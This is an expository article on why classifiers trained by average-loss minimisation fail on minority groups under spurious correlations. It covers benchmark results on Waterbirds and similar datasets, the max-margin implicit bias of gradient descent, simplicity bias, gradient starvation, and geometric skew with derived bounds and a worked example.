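# Why classifiers fail on minority groups under spurious correlations: geometric skew and statistical skew

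## Average-loss training and its failures on minority groups

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between the label and some other property of the input. It holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. A classifier that relies on it can do well on average but badly on examples where the association fails. In a medical example from *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

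The usual test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by placing birds from one photo collection onto land and water scenes from another. Each image has a label, waterbird or landbird, and a background, water or land. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
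|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the images, which make up the majority groups. The remaining 240 images make up the minority groups, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land.

The bird's body is a core feature, a property of the input that predicts the label wherever the model is used. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) calls this an invariant feature, and some papers call it a stable feature. The background is the spurious attribute, which correlates with the label in this training set but may not elsewhere.

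The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $w$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier's output moves towards the correct label. Sorting the examples by group $g$ turns the average into a weighted sum:

$$\hat L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)=\sum_{g}\hat p_g\,\hat L_g(w)$$

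Here $\hat p_g$ is the share of training examples in group $g$, and $\hat L_g$ is the average loss within that group. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land get 73% of the weight in the average loss, and waterbirds on land get 1.2%. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but every minority image wrong.

To catch this kind of failure, researchers report the worst-group error, the highest test error among the groups:

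$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w)=\max_{g}\;\Pr\big[\,w \text{ misclassifies } x \;\big|\; (x,y)\in g\,\big]$$

Worst-group accuracy is one minus the worst-group error, which is the largest of the four group errors. Taking the maximum gives the highest overall error that could result if the group proportions changed after training, because the overall error is a weighted average of the four group errors and cannot exceed the largest of them. The background-only classifier has a worst-group error of 100%.

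Papers differ in how they compute average accuracy on Waterbirds. The test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background-only classifier would have an unweighted average accuracy of 50%. The dataset's creators instead weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, as the dataset's Hugging Face card explains, which raises the same classifier's average to 95%.

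### Three more benchmarks and what ERM scores on them

Most of this literature uses three other datasets alongside Waterbirds. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tabulate the group sizes of all four in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with 162,770 training images. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, which makes the 1,387 blond men by far the smallest group.

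The CivilComments training set contains 269,038 online comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. Of the comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. Some papers combine the label and this attribute into four groups, while others distinguish eight identities and get 16 overlapping groups.

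MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with a negation word and 30% of the pairs without one. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first.

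Papers on this problem usually report results for plain ERM as a baseline. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports them for all four datasets, using the image network ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers three of the four. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reproduces the ERM figures from a shared benchmark suite, Subpop-Bench, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) covers the two text datasets. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

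| ERM row from | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.3 / 57.1 | 82.1 / 68.1 |
| Jo and colleagues | 97.3 / 62.6 | 94.9 / 47.7 | 92.1 / 58.6 | – |
| *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* | 84.1 / 69.1 | 95.0 / 57.6 | 85.4 / 63.2 | 80.9 / 69.5 |
| *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* | – | – | 85.4 / 63.7 | 80.9 / 66.8 |

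Every cell has a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In the top row, the gap ranges from 14 points on MultiNLI to 48 points on CelebA, where the classifier gets more than 95% of all faces right but more than half of its worst group wrong. Replacing the ResNet with a vision transformer doesn't remove the gap. Li and colleagues measured the transformer's worst-group accuracy at 79.0% on Waterbirds and 39.7% on CelebA.

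The exact sizes are less reliable. Many of these rows are older runs that later papers repeat. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) lists 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA as already published values, but its own new ERM runs reached 51.0% and 41.6%. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so the sampling error of that group's accuracy is about two points, and chance in the test images can't explain a difference of more than twenty. The training recipe must matter a good deal. The Subpop-Bench runs, for example, used group labels on the validation data to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping point, which may be why their CelebA result is ten points better. (The lower Waterbirds average in the same row is probably a plain test average without the reweighting.) For MultiNLI, *UNMASK* (2026) reports new runs with a worst-group accuracy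 of 62.1% for BERT and 71.3% for the related model RoBERTa, but its worst group contains only 87 sentence pairs, so a single pair changes the accuracy by more than a point.

CivilComments also fits the pattern less well than Waterbirds and CelebA do. Non-toxic comments far outnumber toxic ones for each of the eight identities, and Jo and colleagues conclude that the problem is closer to ordinary class imbalance than to a misleading attribute within each class.

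A classifier's accuracy on a minority group seems to depend on what the core feature and the spurious attribute look like in the data, as well as on the group's size. Li and colleagues swapped the roles of the two attributes in CelebA, so that the classifier had to predict gender and hair colour became the spurious attribute. The four groups contained the same people as before, and blond men were still the smallest group. Yet plain ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 87.2%, with an average accuracy of 98.6% on the swapped task.

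The networks fail on minority groups even though they can fit the minority training examples. In the original experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM networks trained to convergence classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, training accuracy was 100% in every group, but worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%. The networks classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, but in a way that didn't generalize to new images of waterbirds on land. Many classifiers fit such a training set perfectly, and the question is why training produces one that fails on the minority.

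### Margins, norms and the max-margin classifier

Most theoretical answers to this question are for linear classifiers, where the mathematics is tractable. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's features, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and predicts the label $+1$ if the sum is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. (A feature that always equals 1 can supply an intercept.) The linear case is also relevant to deep networks, because the last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute.

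The margin of an example is its label times the classifier's output, $y\,(w\cdot x)$, and is positive when the prediction is correct. The weight norm $\|w\|=\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots}$ measures how large the weights are. Doubling every weight doubles every margin without changing any predictions, so the size of a margin means little unless it is compared with the norm. Dividing the margin by the norm gives the geometric distance from the example to the boundary where the prediction flips.

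Training data are separable for a given class of models if some model in the class classifies every example correctly. For linear classifiers, this means that some $w$ satisfies $y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)>0$ for all $i$. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, and a linear classifier becomes overparameterised if it has enough features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built such classifiers for Waterbirds in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, computed up to 10,000 random combinations of the resulting features and trained a linear classifier on those combinations. They found that model size itself affects worst-group error.

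When the data are separable, infinitely many weight vectors separate them. One of these has a special status. The max-margin classifier, which textbooks also call the hard-margin support vector machine, is the solution of

$$\min_{w}\;\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\;\text{ for every } i.$$

The 1 on the right is an arbitrary choice of scale, since one can rescale any separating $w$ so that its smallest margin is exactly 1. The closest training example then lies $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so minimizing the norm maximizes that distance.

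Minimising the norm can lead a classifier to use the background even when the bird alone is enough to classify every training image. Suppose the bird and the background are two features, each equal to $+1$ for "water" and $-1$ for "land", and they agree in every training image. A classifier that uses only the bird needs the weights $(1, 0)$ to give every image a margin of 1, and its squared norm is 1. The weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ give the same margins with a squared norm of only $\tfrac12$, so the max-margin classifier spreads its weight equally over both features. If the background feature took the values $\pm 10$ instead, a weight of $0.1$ on it would give the same margin as a weight of 1 on the bird, and the max-margin classifier would put nearly all its weight on the background. The analysis is more complicated for real training sets, which also contain minority examples, where the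 two features disagree.

### Where gradient descent ends up

This matters for ERM only because gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, even though its explicit objective is just to lower the average loss, which it does in small steps. The loss is usually the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for an example with margin $m$, or its multiclass version, the cross-entropy loss. Both are exponentially tailed, meaning that the loss shrinks like $e^{-m}$ once the margin is large.

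On separable data such a loss has no minimum. Once every margin is positive, scaling up the weights raises all the margins and lowers the loss further, so the weight norm grows without limit as training goes on. The predictions depend only on the direction of $w$, though, and the direction does settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it tends to the direction of the max-margin classifier $w^*$:

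$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{w(t)}{\|w(t)\|}=\frac{w^*}{\|w^*\|}$$

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), the other usual reference for this result, also analyzed non-separable data, where the answer is more complicated. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) explains that the limit doesn't depend on where training starts, or on the step size if it is small enough.

The reason lies in which examples still move the weights late in training. For the pure exponential loss $e^{-m}$, the direction of each gradient step is

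$$-\nabla \hat L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}\,y_i x_i,\qquad m_i=y_i\,(w\cdot x_i),$$

so every step adds to $w$ a mixture of the training examples in which example $i$ has the weight $e^{-m_i}$. Take two examples with margins of 5 and 10. The one with the smaller margin counts about 148 times as much. Now let training double the norm without changing the direction, so that the margins become 10 and 20, and the factor grows to about 22,000. Late in training, then, the examples with the smallest margins supply practically the whole gradient. Adding $y_i x_i$ to the weights raises the margin of example $i$, so the laggards catch up until several examples tie for the smallest margin, and from then on the steps consist almost entirely of those. Since the norm keeps growing, whatever the early steps contributed becomes negligible by comparison. What remains is a direction composed only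 of the examples nearest the boundary, each with a positive coefficient, and this is precisely the condition that singles out the max-margin classifier among all the classifiers that separate the data.

This argument depends on the loss having an exponential tail. If the loss instead decayed as a power of the margin, the ratio between the two examples' weights would stay the same as the norm grew, and the examples with larger margins would continue to influence the final direction.

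Theorists have often viewed the result favourably. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses it to explain why trained classifiers generalise. Gradient descent finds a classifier with large margins without an explicit requirement to do so, and statistical learning theory bounds the test error of such a classifier. But standard bounds of this kind concern the average error on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A classifier can satisfy one and still misclassify most waterbirds on land, because they make up only 1.2% of that average.

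It is less clear how far the theorem applies to deep learning. *Position* (2026) cites Lyu and Li (2020), who extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Lyu and Li also kept training image networks after they reached zero training error, and the margins, measured relative to the norm, continued to grow. That fits the theory, but the theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training, and convergence is very slow even for linear classifiers.

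Average-loss training may therefore fail on minority groups for two reasons. The max-margin classifier that training approaches may itself rely on the spurious attribute. Gradient descent may also start relying on that attribute early and not unlearn it before training ends.

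## Tasks where the failure needs explaining

Many failures on minority groups are no puzzle, because the best possible predictor on the training distribution also uses the spurious attribute. This happens whenever the core feature is noisy. Nagarajan and colleagues give an example with two features. The core feature $x_c$ scatters around the label $y=\pm1$, and during training the spurious feature $x_s$ does too, with a larger variance:

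$$x_c\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_c^2),\qquad x_s\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_s^2)$$

If the classes are equally common and the two noises are independent, the best guess is the label that makes the observed pair more likely. The log of the likelihood ratio is

$$\log\frac{p(x_c,x_s\mid y=+1)}{p(x_c,x_s\mid y=-1)}=\frac{(x_c+1)^2-(x_c-1)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}+\frac{(x_s+1)^2-(x_s-1)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}=\frac{2x_c}{\sigma_c^2}+\frac{2x_s}{\sigma_s^2},$$

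so the optimal rule predicts the sign of $x_c/\sigma_c^2+x_s/\sigma_s^2$, which gives the spurious feature a positive weight. (The paper prints the weights as $1/\sigma$. That is right only after rescaling each feature to unit variance, which is the convention in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) for a similar Gaussian model. The conclusion is the same.)

When $\sigma_c=1$ and $\sigma_s=2$, a classifier that uses only the core feature gets 15.9% of examples wrong, and the optimal rule gets 13.2% wrong. If the correlation then reverses, so that $x_s$ scatters around $-y$, the optimal rule's error rises to 25.1%, while the core-only classifier's error stays at 15.9%. Training worked correctly, since ERM is meant to find the rule with the lowest error on the training distribution, and more data would only bring it closer to that rule.

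More training data can even make a classifier generalize worse. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, counting the bits for the model and the bits for the labels given the model. Suppose complicated clues in an image reveal where it came from, and knowing this helps to predict the label. With little data, using these clues adds more bits to the model than it saves on the labels. With enough data, the savings exceed the added bits, so the shortest description uses the clues, and the resulting predictor may fail in a new place.

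The noisy-core effect disappears as the core feature's noise, $\sigma_c$, goes to zero. The ratio of the spurious feature's weight to the core feature's weight is $\sigma_c^2/\sigma_s^2$, which is 0.25 in the example and 0.0025 if $\sigma_c$ falls to 0.1.

Some well-known benchmark failures are of this kind. In Colored MNIST, a classifier has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Colour is the better predictor in training, matching the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) reports a test accuracy of 23.7% for plain ERM when colour and label mostly disagree.

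Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, and hair colour determines it in CelebA. Labelling mistakes aside, the background in Waterbirds adds no information once the bird is known. The best predictor on the training distribution ignores the background, and ERM could drive the loss to zero without it. Yet ERM networks do badly on the minority groups of both datasets.

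### Five constraints that make a task easy

To find out what causes this kind of failure, Nagarajan and colleagues studied only tasks on which a classifier ought to succeed. These "easy-to-learn" tasks meet five constraints, each of which rules out a different, less interesting reason for failure.

1. The core features are fully predictive: some classifier in the model class uses only them and makes no mistakes, in training or afterwards. This excludes the noisy core feature above. If the model class is linear, it also means that a flat boundary in the core features separates the classes.

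2. The core features have the same distribution in training and in testing. Otherwise the test examples could simply be harder. Suppose that examples with $x_c\ge-0.5$ are positive, but the training examples all lie at $\pm2$ and $\pm3$. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, and positive test examples at $-0.4$ fall on the wrong side of it. The spurious attribute has nothing to do with this failure.

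3. Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent. Once we know that an image shows a camel, for instance, the background tells us nothing more about the camel's shape. Without this constraint, the two features can fit together in a way that makes their sum useful. Take positive examples at $(x_c,x_s)=(0.1,0.9)$ and $(1.5,-0.5)$, with negative examples at the mirror-image points. The core feature alone separates the classes, but it needs a weight of 10 to give the first example a margin of 1. The weights $(1,1)$ give every example a margin of exactly 1 at a fiftieth of the squared norm.

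4. During training, the spurious feature is a single number with two possible values, $+B$ and $-B$. This excludes failures in which many weak cues add up to a strong one. If 1,000 independent background features each agree with the label 60% of the time, their majority vote is almost never wrong, and there is effectively no minority group left. For this case, a bound in the paper implies that the max-margin classifier's spurious weights have at least about three times the norm of its core weight.

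5. The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates. Suppose instead that the classifier receives $x_c$ and the sum $x_c+x_s$, with $x_c=y$ and $x_s=\pm0.5$. The sum always has the right sign, so the max-margin classifier uses it as well, with weights $(0.8,0.4)$. This happens even if $x_s$ has no correlation with the label, and the classifier will then fail if $x_s$ becomes large enough at test time. A glitch that brightens one colour channel of a camera could have this effect.

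The last constraint doesn't require the background to have its own pixels. Rotating the whole feature space doesn't change the predictions of the max-margin classifier, so any rotated version of an easy task is just as easy.

### The four-point puzzle

The simplest task that meets all five constraints has one core coordinate and one spurious coordinate. The bird and the background disagree in some images, unlike in the previous section's example, where they always agreed. A training point is $(y,\,yB)$ with probability $p$ and $(y,\,-yB)$ with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is at least one half but less than 1. The four possible points, with core value $\pm1$ and spurious value $\pm B$, correspond to the four groups in Waterbirds.

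Write the classifier's weights as $(w_c,w_s)$. A majority point has the margin $w_c+Bw_s$ and a minority point has the margin $w_c-Bw_s$, whatever the label. The max-margin classifier has to make both at least 1:

$$w_c+Bw_s\ge1,\qquad w_c-Bw_s\ge1\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad w_c\ge1+B|w_s|$$

Its squared norm therefore satisfies

$$w_c^2+w_s^2\;\ge\;(1+B|w_s|)^2+w_s^2\;\ge\;1,$$

with equality only at $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$. The max-margin classifier is $(1,0)$, and it ignores the background completely. (An intercept wouldn't change this, since it raises the margins of one class by exactly as much as it lowers those of the other.)

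This derivation doesn't depend on the probability $p$. The max-margin problem has one constraint for each distinct training point, however many copies of it there are, so one minority image among a million is enough to move all of the weight to the bird. The scale $B$ doesn't matter either. In the earlier example with background values of $\pm10$ and no minority images, a squared norm of about 0.01 was enough to separate the data. Adding one minority image raises the required squared norm to 1, and all of the weight still moves to the bird.

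So the obvious account of the failure doesn't work here. On this account, minority examples are so rare that they contribute next to nothing to the average loss, and training can neglect them. But on separable data gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, and on these four points that classifier is perfect for the minority, however rare it is. (Rarity does matter if training stops early, because gradient descent is very slow to unlearn the weight that it first puts on the background.)

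Yet max-margin classifiers fail on other tasks that meet the same constraints. Nagarajan and colleagues divided the MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and passed each image through a random layer wide enough to make the classes linearly separable. They then appended one spurious coordinate with the values $\pm B$ and completely reversed its correlation with the label in the test data. As the share of majority examples in training rose from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. The core features are fully predictive here, as in the four-point dataset, so the digit images must have some property that the four points lack. Puli and colleagues produced the same failure on the four points by adding coordinates of pure noise, which let a classifier memorise the minority.

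### Accounts that rely on a simpler or faster feature

The best-known rival explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a "slab" feature, on which the two classes occupy alternating intervals, needs more.

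The theorem in that paper is about data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many coordinates of noise. Either of the first two predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues train the first layer of a two-layer network with the hinge loss and prove that, after a constant number of steps, the network relies almost entirely on the linear coordinate. The weights on the slab coordinate are smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, and have barely moved from their starting values.

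Shah and colleagues also ran experiments that go further than their theorem. They stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half of the image revealed the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these images. Randomly replacing the photographs did not change their accuracy, although a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% predictive, while several seven-slab features were fully predictive. The networks had about 95% test accuracy, which fell to chance when the researchers randomised the simple feature. Yet the same networks could learn the slab features perfectly when the simple one was absent.

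That last result closely resembles Waterbirds, in that the learner uses an imperfect shortcut instead of a perfect core feature, but it requires the shortcut to be simpler than the core feature. On the four points, both features are equally simple, with one linear piece each, and only the core feature is always right. The compression account of Marty and colleagues has the same limit. They predict that a learner will use a simple shortcut until it has enough data to justify the more complex core feature, and that the amount it needs grows with the difference in complexity. Without a difference, the learner should use the core feature from the start.

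The line between simplicity and geometry depends on what "simple" means, though. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, call a direction in the data simple if the data vary a lot along it. They show that the max-margin classifier itself favours such directions, because its squared norm equals

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

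where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along direction $k$ and $v_k$ measures how much that direction contributes to the classifier's output. The same contribution costs less norm in a direction with more variance. In this sense even a linear classifier has a simplicity bias, and a bright, high-contrast background is a simple feature. This preference only chooses among classifiers that separate the data, however. On the four points every such classifier has a core weight of at least 1, so making $B$ larger doesn't help the background.

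Gradient starvation explains the failure by how quickly the model learns different features. Once the model uses a quickly learned feature to classify an example with a large margin, that example provides little gradient for learning its other features. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for features that differ in frequency, where learning the frequent ones leaves little gradient for the rare ones. This effect is close to statistical skew.

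In their later paper, Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens when two features have unequal strengths and are coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof applies to very wide networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values, so that the output is nearly linear in the parameters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly proves that, in the same regime, networks learn a stronger spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training.

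There is also some evidence from a real dataset. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the network's outputs, which in theory removes the coupling, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40% to 83%. They tuned four hyperparameters to get this result, so it supports the mechanism only indirectly.

On the four-point dataset with $B=1$, the condition of coupled features fails. Each majority example pushes the weights along $(1,1)$, and each minority example pushes them along $(1,-1)$. These directions are perpendicular, so fitting the majority does not reduce the minority's gradient. With other values of $B$, the two groups interact during training, but the limit is still $(1,0)$.

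*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves a theorem that combines simplicity and speed in a network that learns its features. Each input has $d$ coordinates with values $\pm1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, so it is positive exactly when they differ. Either coordinate alone gives no information about the label. The third coordinate is the spurious one, and it equals the label except in a minority share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

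LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They use about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious coordinate. As $d$ grows, the trained network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority.

In the proof, the spurious weights and the XOR weights both grow exponentially at first, but the initial push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The spurious weights soon give the majority examples large margins. Those examples then produce little gradient, so the XOR weights stall while they are still too small to matter.

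The theorem requires small initial weights, large batches and, most restrictively, a minority share that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so it doesn't cover a fixed share such as the 5% in Waterbirds. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a large enough minority, the network eventually learned XOR in a separate set of neurons and kept the spurious feature. Unlike in the usual benchmark runs, every training batch consists of fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise any. The network also misclassifies minority examples during training, whereas the networks of Sagawa and colleagues fitted their minority images and failed only on new ones.

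The XOR task could meet all five constraints, because a neural network can compute XOR without error. The constraints remove the difference in simplicity only when the model class is linear, because "fully predictive" then means linearly separable. This is why Nagarajan and colleagues prove their results for linear classifiers. In their setting, the core feature is linear and always right, and the spurious one is sometimes wrong, so neither noise nor simplicity in Shah and colleagues' sense can explain a failure.

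### Are the constraints too unrealistic?

One objection is that hardly any real task meets these constraints. Backgrounds come in more than two kinds, and some bird species live only around certain kinds of water. No network receives the animal and the scenery in separate coordinates. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the second constraint may look unrealistic, since the kinds of cows and camels one sees vary from place to place.

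They reply that the constraints are meant to isolate causes, not to describe the world. Breaking a constraint makes it easier to construct a failure, so when an example breaks one, that may be the only reason for the failure. They expect real tasks to have many failure modes besides the two skews, including those that the constraints exclude. They also suggest using the easy tasks as a minimum test, since any method meant to solve the general problem should at least work on them.

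This seems right as an argument about causes. If a classifier still fails when the core feature is noiseless and as simple as the shortcut, noise and complexity aren't necessary for failure. But they may still matter in practice. A stretch of water is probably easier to recognise than a species of bird, so simplicity bias may well account for part of the error on Waterbirds.

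## Geometric skew: fitting the minority costs less than fitting everyone

The max-margin classifier ignores the background on the four points but uses it on the MNIST digits. On the four points, all examples of a class have the same core value, so a thousand of them are no harder to fit than one. Handwritten digits vary, and some 4s look so much like 9s that a classifier needs large weights to give both a margin of 1. A large group of digits will usually contain more of these cases than a small group.

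Nagarajan and colleagues build their definition on this difference. Consider linear classifiers that use only the core features and an intercept. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the one with the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let $w_{\min}$ be the one with the smallest norm that does this for the minority examples, whatever it does to the majority. The geometric skew is the gap between the two norms, and their ratio measures it:

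$$k=\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

The ratio can't exceed 1, because $w_{\text{all}}$ also fits the minority. On the four points it is exactly 1. When $k$ is small, the core features can fit the minority with a much smaller weight norm than they need to fit everyone, so a smaller $k$ means a larger skew.

The closest example lies $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so $k$ is also a ratio of distances. It is the distance from the core-only boundary to the closest example when the boundary is fitted to all the examples, divided by that distance when it is fitted to the minority alone. In a talk on the paper, Nagarajan and colleagues describe the skew as a shrinking of the margin along the core features as the training set grows.

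### Why the shortcut costs less

In real data, fitting more distinct examples with the core features requires a larger norm. The minority is a small part of the training set, so $\|w_{\min}\|$ should be much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$.

The spurious feature doesn't have this problem. It takes only the values $\pm B$, and a weight of $1/B$ on it gives every majority example a margin of 1, however many there are and however odd they look. The same weight gives every minority example a margin of $-1$. Adding $2w_{\min}$ on the core features repairs this, since it contributes at least 2 to each minority margin and brings the total to at least 1. The squared norm of this combination is

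$$\frac{1}{B^2}+4\|w_{\min}\|^2,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$$

for the core features alone. If $B$ is large enough for the first term to be negligible, the combination is cheaper whenever $k$ is below one half. In that case the max-margin classifier can't be the core-only one.

This version of the argument has a gap, because $w_{\min}$ could give some majority examples a negative output, which would cancel part of the margin they get from the spurious feature. The full proof therefore replaces $w_{\min}$ with the smallest-norm core-only classifier that gives the minority a margin of 1 and doesn't misclassify any majority example. The added requirement can only raise the norm, but Nagarajan and colleagues found the two norms approximately equal on MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

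### Bounds on the spurious weight

The informal version of the theorem is for $B=1$. For any task that meets the five constraints, the max-margin classifier's weight $w_s$ on the spurious feature satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{k}\;\le\;w_s\;\le\;\frac1k-1.$$

At $k=0.04$, the weight $w_s$ lies between 0.6 and 24. Moving an example to the opposite background changes its margin by $2w_s$, which is at least 1.2 here. A majority example with a margin of exactly 1 would drop to $-0.2$ or lower, so the classifier would misclassify it.

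At $k=0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11, so changing the background removes at most 0.22 of the margin, and every training example would stay on the correct side. The lower bound reaches zero at $k=\tfrac14$ and gives no information from there on (at $k=0.9$ it is $-0.90$), although the classifier may still rely on the background.

The upper bound has the shorter proof. A positive weight $w_s$ takes $w_s$ away from each minority margin, so the core part of the classifier has to give the minority a margin of $1+w_s$. This costs a norm of at least $(1+w_s)\|w_{\min}\|$. The core-only classifier is always available at a norm of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, so

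$$(1+w_s)\,\|w_{\min}\|\le\|w_{\text{all}}\|,$$

and rearranging gives $w_s\le 1/k-1$. When $k=1$, the bound is zero. On an easy task without geometric skew, then, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature completely.

For the lower bound, suppose that $w_s$ is below 1. The spurious feature can add at most $w_s$ to any margin, so the core part must give every example at least $1-w_s$, at a norm of at least $(1-w_s)\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. The whole classifier also can't cost more than the shortcut combination above:

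$$(1-w_s)\,\|w_{\text{all}}\|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+4\|w_{\min}\|^2}$$

Dividing by $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ gives

$$w_s\;\ge\;1-2\sqrt{k^2+\frac{1}{4\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2}}\;\approx\;1-2k$$

when the norms are large. This is stronger than the published bound, which has $k$ under the root where the proof gives $k^2$. The paper seems to have lost a square in the last step. Since $k$ is at most 1, the published bound is still true, just looser than it needs to be. With the square restored, the lower bound at $k=0.04$ is about 0.92 instead of 0.6, and it stays informative until $k$ reaches one half. (A separate step in the proof shows that the weight is positive if the norm that fits the minority is less than about half the norm that fits the majority.)

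The term $1/(4\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2)$ becomes $1/(4B^2\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2)$ for a general $B$, and it matters when the spurious feature is faint. If $B$ is tiny, a weight of $1/B$ adds so much to the classifier's norm that using the shortcut no longer reduces the norm overall. Holstege and colleagues describe the same dependence on scale.

The theorem bounds a weight, not the classifier's error rate on new minority examples. That error rate also depends on how strongly the examples' core features support the correct label.

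### A worked example

The smallest case needs one core value $x_c$ and one spurious value $x_s$:

| | Core value | Spurious value |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | $y$ | $2y$ |
| Minority | $4y$ | $-2y$ |

The core feature alone separates the classes. It is four times as large in the minority, so the minority is easier to fit. A weight of $\tfrac14$ on the core feature gives the minority a margin of 1, but the majority needs a weight of 1 for the same margin, so $k=\tfrac14$.

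The max-margin classifier minimises $w_c^2+w_s^2$ subject to

$$w_c+2w_s\ge1\quad\text{(majority)},\qquad 4w_c-2w_s\ge1\quad\text{(minority)}.$$

With only the majority constraint, the minimum-norm solution would be $(0.2,0.4)$, but this gives the minority a margin of 0. Both constraints must therefore hold with equality. Adding them gives $5w_c=2$, so $w_c=0.4$ and $w_s=0.3$. The norm of $(0.4,0.3)$ is 0.5, half that of the core-only rule $(1,0)$.

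The classifier gets the point $(y,-2y)$ wrong, which has the majority's usual core value and the minority's background. Its margin there is $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, while the core-only rule would give a margin of 1. This failure happens even though the published lower bound is useless at this value of $k$.

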